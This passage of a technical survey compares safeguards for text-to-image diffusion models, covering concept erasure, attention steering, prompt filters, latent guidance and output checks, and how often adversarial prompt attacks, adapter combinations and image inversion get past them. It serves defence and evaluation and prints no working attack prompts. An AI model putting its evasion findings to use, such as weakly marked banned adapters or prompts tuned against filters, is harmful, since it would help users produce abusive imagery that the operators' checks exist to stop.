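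SCOPE also assumes that an adapter's main subject leaves the strongest mark on its weights. This assumption is reasonable if the uploader only omits the description. But someone who knew about the screening might train an adapter in which a harmless subject dominates and the banned one leaves a weaker mark.

Some images should not be generated, even to check an adapter. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes how to screen LoRAs for child sexual abuse material with linear algebra alone, using the leading singular direction of the LoRA's update, u₁. The signal remains detectable after added noise, rescaling and reduced numerical precision, and the paper recommends the method as one layer of moderation alongside metadata review and image matching.

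The paper also suggests that u₁ could help suppress a concept as well as detect it, which would suit attention steering. By the usual convention, u₁ is an output direction. For a LoRA on the last matrix of a cross-attention layer, this is the direction in which the adapter can add the most to the layer's output. An operator could measure the angle between u₁ and s before accepting the adapter. A small angle would suggest that the existing steering will catch the addition, while a large angle would suggest that a second steering vector is needed. This check would need testing, since an adapter usually changes many layers and u₁ may also contain harmless parts of the adapter's subject.

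Screening adapters one file at a time can miss the effects of combining them. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), which screens uploads without generating images, covers adapters trained directly on harmful material but not combinations of adapters or merged models. *LoRango* (2026) shows that two adapters that each look harmless can change the output when a user loads them together.

Hosts can close most of this gap by restricting which adapters users load. A host could accept only adapters from an approved list, remeasure the steering vectors with each one loaded, and run the tuned-prompt tests of Section 4 on the result. This quickly becomes impractical if users can combine adapters, because twenty adapters form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each combination's behavior also depends on the strength α that the user gives each adapter. If users can load only one adapter at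 a time, at a fixed strength, the host has 20 cases to test.

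## Why not simply steer harder?

If steering fails to remove a concept, the operator can increase the steering strength, β. A steering vector that is 60 degrees off needs β = 4 to remove the concept completely (Section 2). But a higher β also changes harmless content more. Suppose s = (1, 0) is the vector for nudity, and a patch showing a clothed person is (1, 4) because s also captures something about people in general. CASteer turns the patch into (0, 4) at β = 1 and (−3, 4) at β = 4. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because the patch's dot product with s is positive.

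Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AdaVD, argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that some damage of this kind is unavoidable with any erasure method. Their argument starts from the fact that related concepts produce similar activations.

### A lower bound on the side effects

Take every prompt that makes the model draw a horse, and record the output of one cross-attention layer at one denoising step, averaged over the image patches. The resulting set of vectors is the horse's *concept region*. Wang and colleagues widen each region by a small radius ρ, so that it also includes nearby points, and define four quantities:

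- κ, the overlap, is the share of the horse region's volume that also lies in the region of some other concept.
- ε, the robustness, is a limit on the probability of a horse after erasure. It must hold for every possible prompt, so a lower ε means stronger erasure.
- γ, the preservation error, is a limit on how far the erasure moves the activations of prompts for other concepts, on average.
- L, the smoothness constant, links activations to pictures. Moving an activation by a distance x changes the probability of a horse by at most Lx.

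Their theorem is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

The proof has four steps.

1. Before erasure, a prompt in the horse region draws a horse with probability 1. Afterwards the probability is at most ε, so it has fallen by at least 1 − ε.
2. By the smoothness assumption, the prompt's activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
3. A share κ of the prompts for other concepts also falls in the horse region, and these prompts move at least as far.
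4. Averaging over all prompts for other concepts, including any that don't move, gives at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

Wang and colleagues estimate κ at 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. If no prompt may succeed more than 5% of the time, the movement γ must be at least 0.81 × 0.95/L = 0.77/L for horses and 0.26/L for castles. With their estimate of L = 0.174, these minimums are 4.4 and 1.5. For comparison, six erasure methods moved the horse prompts themselves by about 6 to 16 in the same units.

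### How far the proof reaches

The third step of the proof is the weakest, because it treats κ, which is a share of the horse region, as a share of the prompts for other concepts. The tests use a list of 65 concepts, of which seven count as neighbours of the horse, and the researchers describe the overlap with the rest as negligible. Even if every prompt for a neighbour fell in the horse region, that would be 7 of the 64 other concepts, or 11% of the prompts, and the bound would drop from 0.77/L to 0.10/L. The appendix covers this step with an extra assumption, which it justifies by supposing that prompts spread evenly over their regions, but an even spread wouldn't be enough to justify it.

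The smoothness assumption also limits which prompts can share a region. Under this assumption, a donkey prompt with exactly the same activation as a horse prompt would have to produce horses just as often. The prompts that must move are therefore mainly those that already produce horses under another name, such as prompts for a mare. A prompt at a distance ρ from the original region may need to move only (1 − ε)/L − ρ.

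Smoothness limits how much a picture can change when its activation moves, but it doesn't set a minimum. Steering could move the activation for a donkey prompt a long way, and the model could still draw a donkey.

Wang and colleagues checked smoothness by varying the prompts on the original model, but their proof compares the original model with the erased one. They also assume that erasure always moves the target's activations by some minimum distance. They confirmed sizeable movements for six fine-tuning methods. But SEOT, which edits the prompt's embeddings during generation, stopped 82.6% of direct requests with no measurable movement at the layer where they compared methods. A steering method that acts after that layer could do the same. The theorem would then hold only with a very large L, which would make its bound weak.

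Finally, the theorem concerns robustness against every prompt, including optimised ones. It doesn't establish how much an operator must give up to achieve the weaker goal of a low average failure rate on the prompts users normally send.

### Thirteen methods, five targets

The experiments are stronger evidence of a trade-off than the proof is. Wang and colleagues used thirteen methods to erase dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested each method with prompts that named the target and with indirect prompts built from words that often appear with it in captions, such as "jockey" and "racetrack" for horses. The *indirect recovery rate* is the share of images from the indirect prompts that still show the target. They also measured how often prompts for neighbouring concepts still worked, relative to the original model.

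| Method | What it changes | Direct requests stopped | Indirect recovery | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | n/a | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | Attention weights | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | Prompt embeddings | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| SAeUron | Selected internal features | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0% |
| SAFREE | Mainly prompt embeddings | 91.4% | 8.4% | 64.7% |
| SLD, strongest preset | Noise prediction | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
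| AdvUnlearn | Weights, trained against attacks | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| STEREO | Weights, trained against attacks | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

No method stopped more than 90% of direct requests while keeping more than 80% of neighbours. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target, came closest, stopping 94.2% of requests and keeping 76.4% of neighbours. The four inference-time defences (SEOT, SAeUron, SAFREE and SLD) differ widely in how many neighbours they keep, so leaving the weights unchanged doesn't by itself protect the neighbours.

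Some of the averages combine very different results for different targets. SAeUron kept 64% to 86% of the neighbours of bears, horses and cats but only 4% of the neighbours of dogs. Its average doesn't include castles. SEOT's indirect recovery rate for dogs was 30.0%, slightly higher than the 27.0% with no defence.

SPM, the adapter from Section 3, wasn't among the thirteen methods. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on nudity. It gave little protection against an attacker, as two attacks that optimise text succeeded 91.6% and 96.5% of the time. It preserved harmless images well, with a CLIP score of 0.310 on ordinary captions, compared with 0.311 for the original model.

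### What counts as a neighbour?

The damage often grew with the overlap, but the choice of method mattered far more. STEREO kept 32.0% of the neighbours of castles (κ = 0.27), 14.7% for horses (0.81) and 1.8% for dogs (0.89). ESD, a less aggressive fine-tuning method, kept 93.5% of the neighbours of dogs, its best result on any of the five targets, while stopping 75% of direct requests. In a further test of four methods on five new targets, the average share of neighbours kept fell only from 65.0% for snakes (0.37) to 58.8% for cars (0.83).

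The choice of neighbours also inflates the apparent damage. The neighbours for dogs were puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, which are all dogs, so a method that stops drawing labradors after an operator asks it to erase dogs has arguably done what was asked. The neighbours for horses include mares, stallions, foals and ponies, and mares alone account for 0.78 of the estimated overlap of 0.81. The classifier also gives each picture only one label, so if a request for a dog produces a husky and the classifier labels it "husky", the picture counts as a successful erasure.

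Castles make a fairer test, since their neighbours are mostly other kinds of building, such as palaces and cathedrals. The trade-off nearly disappears for castles. SEOT stopped 98% of direct requests and kept 98.2% of neighbours, while AdvUnlearn stopped 100% and kept 83.1%. STEREO kept only 32.0% of neighbours, which looks like unnecessary damage. However, castles were easy to defend against indirect recovery, because indirect prompts produced one only 9.5% of the time even with no defence.

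The overlap is only an estimate. The researchers recorded activations for 50 prompts per concept and measured the share of the target's activations that were close to a neighbour's activation. For castles, the result was 0.77 at denoising step 10 but 0.27 at step 25, and it ranged from 0 to 0.39 across layers. They rely on the ranking of concepts, which was more stable.

Their closest numerical test of the theorem combines movements from one layer with overlaps from another. They calculated which L would make the bound exact for STEREO on each target and found nearly the same value every time, between 0.0032 and 0.0035. But with overlaps from the same layer as the movements, which the paper also reports, L ranges from about 0.0015 for cats to 0.0050 for castles.

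The targets were all objects, so the results may not carry over to nudity, violence or artistic styles. Nudity probably overlaps heavily with harmless pictures of people, which fits PURE's results in Section 3, where erasing nudity also damaged nearby harmless concepts. The evidence for joint attention is also thin. On FLUX, the overlap estimate was near 1 even for airplanes and teapots, so it is useless there. Erasing dogs, cats or castles from FLUX with ESD preserved only 36% to 41% of neighbouring concepts but at least 95% of unrelated objects, so selective damage does occur in newer models.

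### Training against attacks

The most robust methods retrain the model on inputs that bring the erased concept back. AdvUnlearn alternates between searching for such inputs and training the model to suppress them. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) instead searches thoroughly for these inputs first, then erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning that uses a harmless anchor concept to limit damage to the model.

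Li and colleagues think a better target can improve the balance. When they erased the word "nudity" with ESD, the model's response to "naked" changed a lot, but its responses to "sexual" and "erotic" changed little. AEGIS therefore searches for an embedding near the centre of the group of related meanings and trains the model away from that. Using this target in ESD lowered the success rate of an optimised-text attack from 76.1% to 26.1%.

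AEGIS also limits how far the weights drift from their original values. Let g_r be the difference between the current and the original weights, and g_e the gradient of the erasing loss. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. If the dot product of g_e and g_r is negative, the next step would carry the weights further from the original, so AEGIS replaces g_e with

ĝ = g_e − ω(⟨g_e, g_r⟩/‖g_r‖²) g_r

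For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_e = (−2, 3), then ω = 1 gives (0, 3), which removes the part of the step that increases the drift. AEGIS starts with ω near 0, so that erasure comes first, and raises it during training. The attack succeeded 26.2% of the time without this correction and 8.5% of the time with the full method. The correction also improved image quality, lowering FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones as a group, from 19.8 to 17.4 (lower is better). So at least part of the trade-off in earlier methods was avoidable.

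In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) blame poor adversarial examples. Their method, S-GRACE, retrains the text encoder. It uses the original encoder to keep its adversarial embeddings close in meaning to the target concept, maps them to a similar but harmless concept, and holds a set of related prompts fixed. Erasing a concept takes four minutes, compared with 40 for STEREO and 1,170 for AdvUnlearn.

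A low attack success rate means little on its own, as ablation tests by Yin and colleagues show. When they switched off either the harmless replacement or the protection for related prompts, the attack success rate fell from 12.7% to zero, but FID rose from 15.0 to about 90 because the model no longer produced coherent pictures of anything. A milder change, using 16 adversarial embeddings instead of 8, lowered the success rate only to 12.0% and raised FID to 16.0.

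### Pushing only so far

Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring is the most direct attempt to limit the strength of erasure. It permanently edits the weights that produce cross-attention keys and values, so it isn't steering, but it acts on the same layers. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, train the edit with two main losses:

push = max(sim(new, old) − m_push, 0)

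pull = max(m_pull − sim(new, generic)/sim(old, generic), 0)

Here "old" and "new" are the target's key or value vector before and after the edit, "generic" is the original vector for a broader concept such as "person", and sim is the cosine similarity. The push loss drops to zero once the new vector is different enough from the old one, so training pushes it no further. The pull loss keeps a set share of the target's original similarity to the generic concept. With the paper's setting of m_pull = 0.40, a target that starts with a similarity of 0.9 must stay above 0.36, and one that starts at 0.4 must stay above 0.16.

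Chatthee and colleagues also tested whether erasing one celebrity damaged images of others that the method hadn't seen during training, such as Will Smith after the erasure of Barack Obama. Their method gave the best balance between erasure and preservation for celebrities, artistic styles and branded characters or products. For nudity, it performed about as well as DUO, which trains the model to prefer safe images, but they had no set of neighbouring concepts to test.

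It was much less robust than STEREO. An attack that optimises text prompts to produce nudity succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 8% for STEREO and 47% for DUO. An attack that optimises embeddings succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 4% for STEREO and 1% for DUO. But its pictures for ordinary captions stayed much closer to the original model's, with a CMMD distance of 1.43, compared with 6.44 for DUO and 139.47 for STEREO. The researchers suggest adding STEREO's search for adversarial inputs to their method, but they haven't tested the combination.

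### Do harmless images pay for robustness?

The papers differ on how robust these methods are. The table gives success rates for the same optimised-text attack, tested on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Defence | Li and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Chatthee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73.2% | 80.0% | 92% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.8% | 21.1% | n/a |
| STEREO | 14.1% | 31.0% | 8% |
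| AEGIS | 8.5% | n/a | n/a |
| S-GRACE | n/a | 12.7% | n/a |
| Push–Pull | n/a | n/a | 83% |

AdvUnlearn probably did worse in the AEGIS tests because Li and colleagues applied every baseline to the U-Net, although AdvUnlearn can also train the text encoder. The figures for AEGIS and S-GRACE come from different test set-ups, so the small gap between them is weak evidence of which is more robust. S-GRACE also has a clear weakness that this attack does not expose. An attack on embeddings succeeded against it 59.9% of the time, about as often as against AdvUnlearn (57.8%) and far more often than against STEREO (5.6%).

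The measured damage to harmless images depends on which images the researchers check. Srivatsan and colleagues describe STEREO as "largely preserving utility", and Yin and colleagues' results for ordinary captions partly support this. In their nudity test, STEREO lowered the CLIP score only from 31.3 to 30.2 and raised FID from 14.1 to 15.7. STEREO scores much worse on CMMD, perhaps because Chatthee and colleagues compare its images with the original model's output, so even good images count against it if they look different. In Wang and colleagues' object tests, STEREO kept 70.8% of unrelated objects but only 18.0% of neighbours of the erased object, while AdvUnlearn kept 99.4% and 71.5%, respectively.

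Tests on ordinary captions can therefore miss most of the damage. Li and colleagues present AEGIS as moving beyond the usual trade-off, but they measured preservation with FID and CLIP scores, as Yin and colleagues did for S-GRACE. Neither paper reports a rate for neighbouring concepts, so their results don't contradict Wang and colleagues' claim that damage to such concepts is unavoidable.

Wang and colleagues believe that methods can still improve within the limit. They recommend moving activations only in the directions that erasure requires and estimating the overlap before choosing a target. CARE already does the first by protecting directions used by concepts meant to be kept, and DSS moves activations toward nearby harmless captions. But none of these trade-off studies includes CASteer, AdaVD, CARE or DSS. An operator would have to find out how much harder it can steer by raising the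 strength in stages and counting both the nude images that still get through and the requests for swimmers, statues and medical drawings that no longer work.

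## How do other inference-time filters compare?

Besides attention steering, a hosted service can check the prompt, edit the encoded prompt before it reaches the image network, redirect the denoising, or inspect the finished picture. A safeguard's position in this process limits what it can catch. A prompt filter can't detect content that comes from a starting image or a LoRA, whereas an output classifier checks the finished picture regardless of where the content came from (Section 1).

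### Checking the prompt

SafeGuider, the prompt filter from Section 4, classifies prompts by meaning instead of matching words. A trained recogniser uses the encoded end-of-text token, which summarises the prompt, to label the prompt safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, SafeGuider searches for a safer version using beam search, a method that tries many small changes, keeps the best few and builds on those in the next round. The user should then get a harmless picture instead of a refusal.

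Latent Guard also judges the encoded prompt, but it compares the prompt with a list of banned concepts and blocks any match.

Both filters decide before generation starts, so neither can consider how the model processes the prompt. Gong and colleagues raise this objection to SafeGuider. It is consistent with their own gate test, in which cross-attention activations were a far better basis than text for judging misleading prompts (Section 4).

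### Projecting the prompt's tokens

SAFREE edits the encoded prompt. It encodes a list of unsafe keywords and treats all combinations of their vectors as a "toxic subspace". If the keyword vectors are the columns of a matrix C, the projection onto that subspace is

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

and SAFREE keeps only the part of a harmful token p that lies outside it:

p′ = (I − P)p

Suppose the keywords have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). They span the first two dimensions, so removing that span turns a token (2, 3, 4) into (0, 0, 4). Removing only the first keyword's direction would leave (0, 3, 4).

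SAFREE's projection is CASteer's subtraction at β = 1, extended to several directions and applied before the network. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a single edit at that point affects every cross-attention layer. SAFREE also weakens some frequencies in the latent during denoising to reduce unsafe features that remain after the projection.

Tan, Wang and Wang (*DTVI*, 2026) argue that editing individual tokens misses harmful meaning that the text encoder spreads over the whole sequence. AdaVD has the same problem when several words each carry part of a concept (Section 2).

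SAFREE's results vary widely by type of harm. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the 60 I2P prompts that Q16 rated most harmful in each category. A vision-language model judged whether each picture was still relevant to the category without showing its full harm. SAFREE raised the share of pictures that met both conditions from 15.0% to 81.7% for shocking content and from 36.7% to 73.3% for violence. The share rose only slightly for harassment (25.0% to 28.3%) and fell for self-harm (43.3% to 36.7%).

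When SAFREE had to suppress all seven categories at once, its average dropped from 54.5% to 41.9%. Kil and colleagues attribute this largely to pictures that no longer show anything relevant. That doesn't explain the result for shocking content, where only 6.7% of pictures were irrelevant and the share of fully harmful ones rose from 16.7% to 68.3%. A broad subspace also lies close to many harmless tokens, which may make it harder for SAFREE to tell which tokens to edit.

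### Guiding the denoising

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), by Schramowski and colleagues, leaves the prompt alone and corrects the network's prediction at each step. It starts from the guided prediction ε̃ of Section 1. In the form that Kil and colleagues give, it then subtracts the pull of an unsafe description h:

ε_safe = ε̃ − γ ⊙ (ε(z_t, h) − ε(z_t))

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of the latent gets its own multiplier, γ. This multiplier sets the strength of the correction and is zero wherever the image isn't heading toward h. If the guided prediction at one entry is 5 and the unsafe pull there is 2, then γ = 1.5 lowers the prediction to 5 − 1.5 × 2 = 2, while γ = 0 leaves it at 5. The unsafe prediction requires a third network run at each step, in addition to the two that classifier-free guidance already needs.

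SLD has an advantage over cross-attention steering because it corrects the network's final output, so a concept that enters through the pooled embedding can't bypass it. The unsafe prediction also depends on the current latent, so the correction can respond to content from a starting image. SLD's weakness is that a single description, h, has to represent every kind of harm. Kil and colleagues argue that this kind of guidance leaves the harm in place when it is weak and distorts harmless features when it is strong.

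Their measurements support the argument. On 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, the strongest preset lowered the share of pictures with full nudity only from 63.8% to 46.1%. The two mildest presets raised it, to 73.0% and 66.9%. The cause is unclear, but with 1,000 prompts, the larger increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The strongest preset also moved ordinary pictures furthest from the original model's, with an FID of 18.46 compared with 11.09 for the weakest.

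### Checking the finished picture

Stable Diffusion's own safety checker turns the finished picture into a CLIP vector, compares that vector with stored vectors for unwanted concepts, and withholds the picture if any similarity exceeds the threshold for that concept.

Gong and colleagues compared filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 100 ordinary prompts per concept. The table gives the share of images in which a detector still found the concept.

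| Concept | No filter | Latent Guard (prompt) | SLD (denoising) | Safety checker (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4% | 21.0% | 17.8% | 7.8% |
| Violence | 85.0% | 24.0% | 59.0% | 85.0% |
| Political content | 90.0% | 17.0% | 57.0% | 85.0% |
| Weapons | 92.0% | 39.0% | 66.5% | 92.0% |
| "Ugly face" | 71.5% | 50.0% | 5.5% | 71.5% |

The safety checker did best on sexual content, where it stopped about 89% of the unwanted pictures, and had no effect on violence or weapons. The pattern fits a checker whose stored concepts are sexual. Checking only finished pictures doesn't explain the failure, because blood and guns are visible in them. An operator who wants to block violence therefore needs a different classifier to check the finished pictures.

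An output classifier can also be attacked when users can supply images. Tan and colleagues note that MMA-Diffusion, besides using adversarial prompts, changes input images to try to get pictures past such a classifier.

### Filters under tuned prompts

Two of these filters also went through Gong and colleagues' adversarial tests. The table uses the same attacks as Section 4.

| Prompts | Made for each filter? | SafeGuider | SLD |
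|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, sexual content | No | 3.5% | 25.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell, cars | No | 56.0% | 93.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | No | 4.1% | 18.2% |
| NSFW-200, as written | No | 3.5% | 15.0% |
| NSFW-200, reworked | Yes | 36.3% | 69.0% |
| Nudity, second attack | Yes | 11.5% | 52.5% |
| Nudity, third attack | Yes | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| Weapons, second attack | Yes | 47.0% | 41.0% |
| Weapons, third attack | Yes | 59.0% | 58.0% |

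Tuning raised the rate at which SafeGuider let attacks through on NSFW-200 about tenfold, and SLD's rate nearly fivefold. These filters therefore lost protection too, as steering did in Section 4. Under the second attack on nudity, SafeGuider did slightly better than DSS, which let through 13.0%.

SafeGuider performs well mostly on sexual content. It let through 56.0% of car prompts that had not been tuned to evade it, which suggests that its recogniser had learned little about cars. A filter can therefore fail on an unfamiliar concept even when the user is not trying to bypass it.

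Tan and colleagues also tested SLD on SneakyPrompt prompts, and its strongest preset removed 87.5% of the unsafe images. They made one set of 181 prompts and ran it against every defence, while Gong and colleagues searched for new prompts against each one. This probably explains much of the gap between 87.5% and the 69.0% in the table, although the presets and detectors may also differ.

### Steering the text and the attention together

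Tan and colleagues published DTVI in March 2026. It combines an edit to the encoded prompt with CASteer's cross-attention steering and covers seven categories of harm.

The text stage works on the whole encoded prompt X, a matrix with one row per token:

1. A linear classifier, trained on harmful prompts from all seven categories, supplies a direction w_c for each category.
2. DTVI subtracts each token's component along every w_c and rescales the result to its original size.
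3. It then shifts the embedding away from the average difference between unsafe prompts and their safe counterparts.
4. If the total change exceeds 10% of the size of X, DTVI scales it down to 10%.

The third step is necessary because the first trains a classifier only on harmful prompts. That classifier learns what separates sexual prompts from violent ones, but not what all harmful prompts have in common, because shared features don't help it tell the categories apart. The safe counterparts provide the missing contrast between harmful and safe prompts.

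The attention stage subtracts a steering vector v_c for each category from the cross-attention output h, with CASteer's clipping and β = 2:

h′ = h − Σ max(0, 2⟨h, v_c⟩) v_c

CASteer averaged the vectors in its own test on all seven categories (Section 2), which weakens each one. DTVI's sum keeps them at full strength but overcorrects where they overlap. If two category vectors are 60 degrees apart and a patch contains one unit of the first, the sum turns that unit into −1.5 instead of the −1 that the first vector alone would give.

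Tan and colleagues tested each stage separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their results for attention steering alone are the closest available test of CASteer on adversarial prompts. Steering alone removed 90.0% of the unsafe images from MMA-Diffusion prompts, 68.8% from P4D, another public set, and 74.0% from I2P's sexual prompts. With both stages on, the figures were 97.5%, 86.7% and 94.7%. All the prompts came from fixed sets, so the results don't show how well an attack tuned against CASteer would work.

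DTVI has no gate, so it also changes harmless prompts. On ordinary captions, its FID against the undefended model's pictures was 20.5. SafeRedir, which redirects only the prompts it classifies as unsafe, had an FID of 4.4 but removed fewer unsafe images on average (89.2%, compared with DTVI's 94.4%). Tan and colleagues justify leaving out a gate by arguing that a gated method gives no protection when its gate misses an unsafe prompt. Most of the change to harmless pictures comes from DTVI's text stage, which had an FID of 19.3 on its own, compared with 12.7 for attention steering. Raising the 10% cap removed more unsafe images but also raised FID, to 27.7 at the highest setting.

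### Guidance that depends on the region

Example-based spatial guidance (EBSG), published by Kil and colleagues in November 2026, builds on SLD's idea. It divides a broad harm into families. For sexual content, these are naked bodies, sexual acts, exposed body parts and suggestive poses. Each family has harmless counterparts, such as "clothed person".

1. At each step, EBSG compares the pull of the user's prompt on the latent with the pull of a general description of the harm. Once the cosine between them exceeds a threshold, guidance stays on for the rest of the image.
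2. Cross-attention maps show which parts of the latent match each family. EBSG probes the maps with both keywords and example pictures, because a metaphorical prompt may produce a recognisable scene without any revealing word.
3. In each matching region, EBSG adds s · M ⊙ (d_safe − d_harm) to the prediction. M is the mask for the region, s is the strength, and d_harm and d_safe are the pulls of the harmful family and its counterpart.

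The gate's threshold for nudity is a cosine of 0.6, or 53 degrees. AdaVD's gate is half open at 22 degrees, though the two gates compare different quantities. An attacker would also have to keep the cosine below the threshold at every step, because a single crossing switches the guidance on for all remaining steps.

Kil and colleagues compared the methods on four public sets of adversarial nudity prompts, measuring the share of pictures that showed full nudity.

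| Prompts | Number | No defence | SLD, strongest | SAFREE | EBSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiff | 142 | 33.1% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 79 | 50.6% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 2.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 | 63.8% | 46.1% | 20.2% | 15.4% |
| P4D | 151 | 74.2% | 25.8% | 21.2% | 2.6% |

EBSG did best on all four sets, but its lead over SAFREE was small on MMA-Diffusion, the largest. On the seven I2P categories, it raised the share of acceptable pictures from 35.0% to 73.6% when it handled one category at a time and to 73.1% when it handled all seven at once. It also works with joint attention. On Stable Diffusion 3, it raised the I2P average from 41.2% to 65.0%, compared with 47.9% for SAFREE.

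Removing the gate, so that guidance ran at every step, lowered the I2P average from 73.6% to 63.8% and made ordinary images match their captions less well.

The extra predictions mean each image takes about 5.3 times as much computation as an undefended one. Much of this is avoidable, since EBSG with 10 denoising steps matched or beat the other inference-time methods with 50. None of the four prompt sets came from an attack on EBSG itself, so its gate has not yet been tested the way DSS's gate was.

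### Repairing the picture before it is finished

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, August 2026) runs an image classifier during generation. This "auditor" was trained on 82,000 images labelled safe, nudity or violence. It checks the picture at the last two denoising steps, because earlier pictures are mostly noise.

If the auditor flags a picture, GuardPaint masks the region with the highest risk scores and has an inpainting model (one that redraws part of a picture) produce five replacements. The auditor scores each for safety, visual quality and fidelity to the prompt. GuardPaint puts the best one back into the latent only if it makes the picture safer and meets minimum scores for quality and fidelity.

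This design has two gaps that a plain output filter would not have. First, if no replacement qualifies, GuardPaint gives the user the original picture, which the auditor has already flagged as unsafe. In a small test with ten adversarial prompts, this happened in 37.5% of repair attempts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 16.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and none on FLUX.1-dev. A host could close this gap by withholding the picture. Second, the mask starts from the top 15% of the risk map, so it may not cover all of a large unsafe region unless it is later widened enough.

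The auditor missed 22% of the nude images and 11% of the violent ones in its test set. Its training labels count classical art with nudity as safe, so an operator with a stricter policy would see more misses.

Attack success rates fell in every combination of model and attack that Dhoot and colleagues report, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Prompts | No defence | GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|---|
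| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| SDXL | MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% |
| FLUX.1-dev | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |

DACA uses a language model to rewrite prompts in innocent-sounding terms. The undefended rates come from a published benchmark, not from the researchers' own runs, so small differences, such as 8.25% versus 6.99%, could reflect a change in set-up. The undefended rates are also low. MMA-Diffusion prompts reached 93.6% against undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 in Gong and colleagues' tests, so they give a defence far more opportunity to fail.

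Repair is slow, taking 7 to 8 seconds per flagged step on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and about 20 seconds on FLUX. Dhoot and colleagues list an attack on the auditor as an open threat. A user who knew how the auditor worked might find plainly unsafe images that score below its trigger threshold.

### Removing the visual route

VisualErase, from October 2026, retrains the model's weights, so it isn't an inference-time filter. Its tests are still useful here because they include recovery without text, which a filter that reads only the prompt cannot prevent.

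Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VISUALERASE*, start from pairs of pictures. In each pair, the source shows the unwanted concept, and an edited counterpart shows the same scene without it, for instance with clothing added. They encode the two as z_src and z_ref and mix noise ε into the source:

z_t = αz_src + σε

A network that predicts the noise ε̂ is implicitly predicting the clean picture (z_t − σε̂)/α. The researchers want that picture to be the counterpart, so they set it equal to z_ref and solve for the noise:

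ε_target = (z_t − αz_ref)/σ = ε + (α/σ)(z_src − z_ref)

The network learns to predict the true noise plus α/σ times the difference between the source picture and its harmless counterpart, so denoising removes the concept along with the noise. For example, if α = 0.8, σ = 0.6, ε = 1, z_src = 5 and z_ref = 2, the target is 1 + (0.8/0.6)(5 − 2) = 5. The network learns this target both with the source's prompt and with an empty prompt. A further loss keeps its predictions for the harmless counterparts close to the original model's.

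The researchers tested seven attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Six of them search for text or embeddings. The seventh, TINA+, needs no prompt. It uses inversion, which works backwards from a picture to the noise that would produce it.

| Concept | TINA+, no defence | TINA+, STEREO | TINA+, VisualErase | VisualErase, worst of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 76.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
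| Taylor Swift | 100.0% | 94.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Nudity | 42.4% | 47.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

STEREO, one of the most robust methods in Section 6, blocked nearly all the text-based attacks in these tests but did little against TINA+. Some of what TINA+ recovers may come from the picture it starts with rather than from the model itself, though VisualErase's low recovery rates show that starting with a picture doesn't guarantee recovery.

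Xiang and colleagues ran two further tests on Van Gogh's style. TINA+ succeeded 66.0% of the time after training with only the source's prompt, but only 2.0% of the time after training with only the empty prompt. When they used the full training method but let it change only the cross-attention keys and values, where AdaVD also intervenes, TINA+ still succeeded 46.0% of the time. They didn't test attention steering, but the result fits Section 2's argument about concepts that no token carries.

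### Do layers fail independently?

An operator can combine several of these safeguards. If two filters each miss 10% of unsafe requests and their errors are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the joint miss rate for two filters with miss rates m₁ and m₂ is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, both miss 1% + 9% × ρ of them, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5.5%, and at a correlation of 1 the second filter catches nothing that the first misses.

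SafeGuider, SAFREE and AdaVD are likely to fail on some of the same prompts because they all depend on the output of the same text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Wording that disguises a concept in that output can get past all three.

There is little direct evidence on whether filters miss the same images, because most comparisons report each filter's miss rate but not which images it missed. Tan and colleagues tested DTVI's two stages separately, which allows a rough check. If the stages' failures are unrelated, the share of images that gets past both should equal the product of the shares that get past each stage alone.

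| Prompts | Text stage leaves | Attention stage leaves | Expected if unrelated | Both together leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual | 20.0% | 26.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 44.4% | 10.0% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| P4D | 73.0% | 31.3% | 22.8% | 13.3% |

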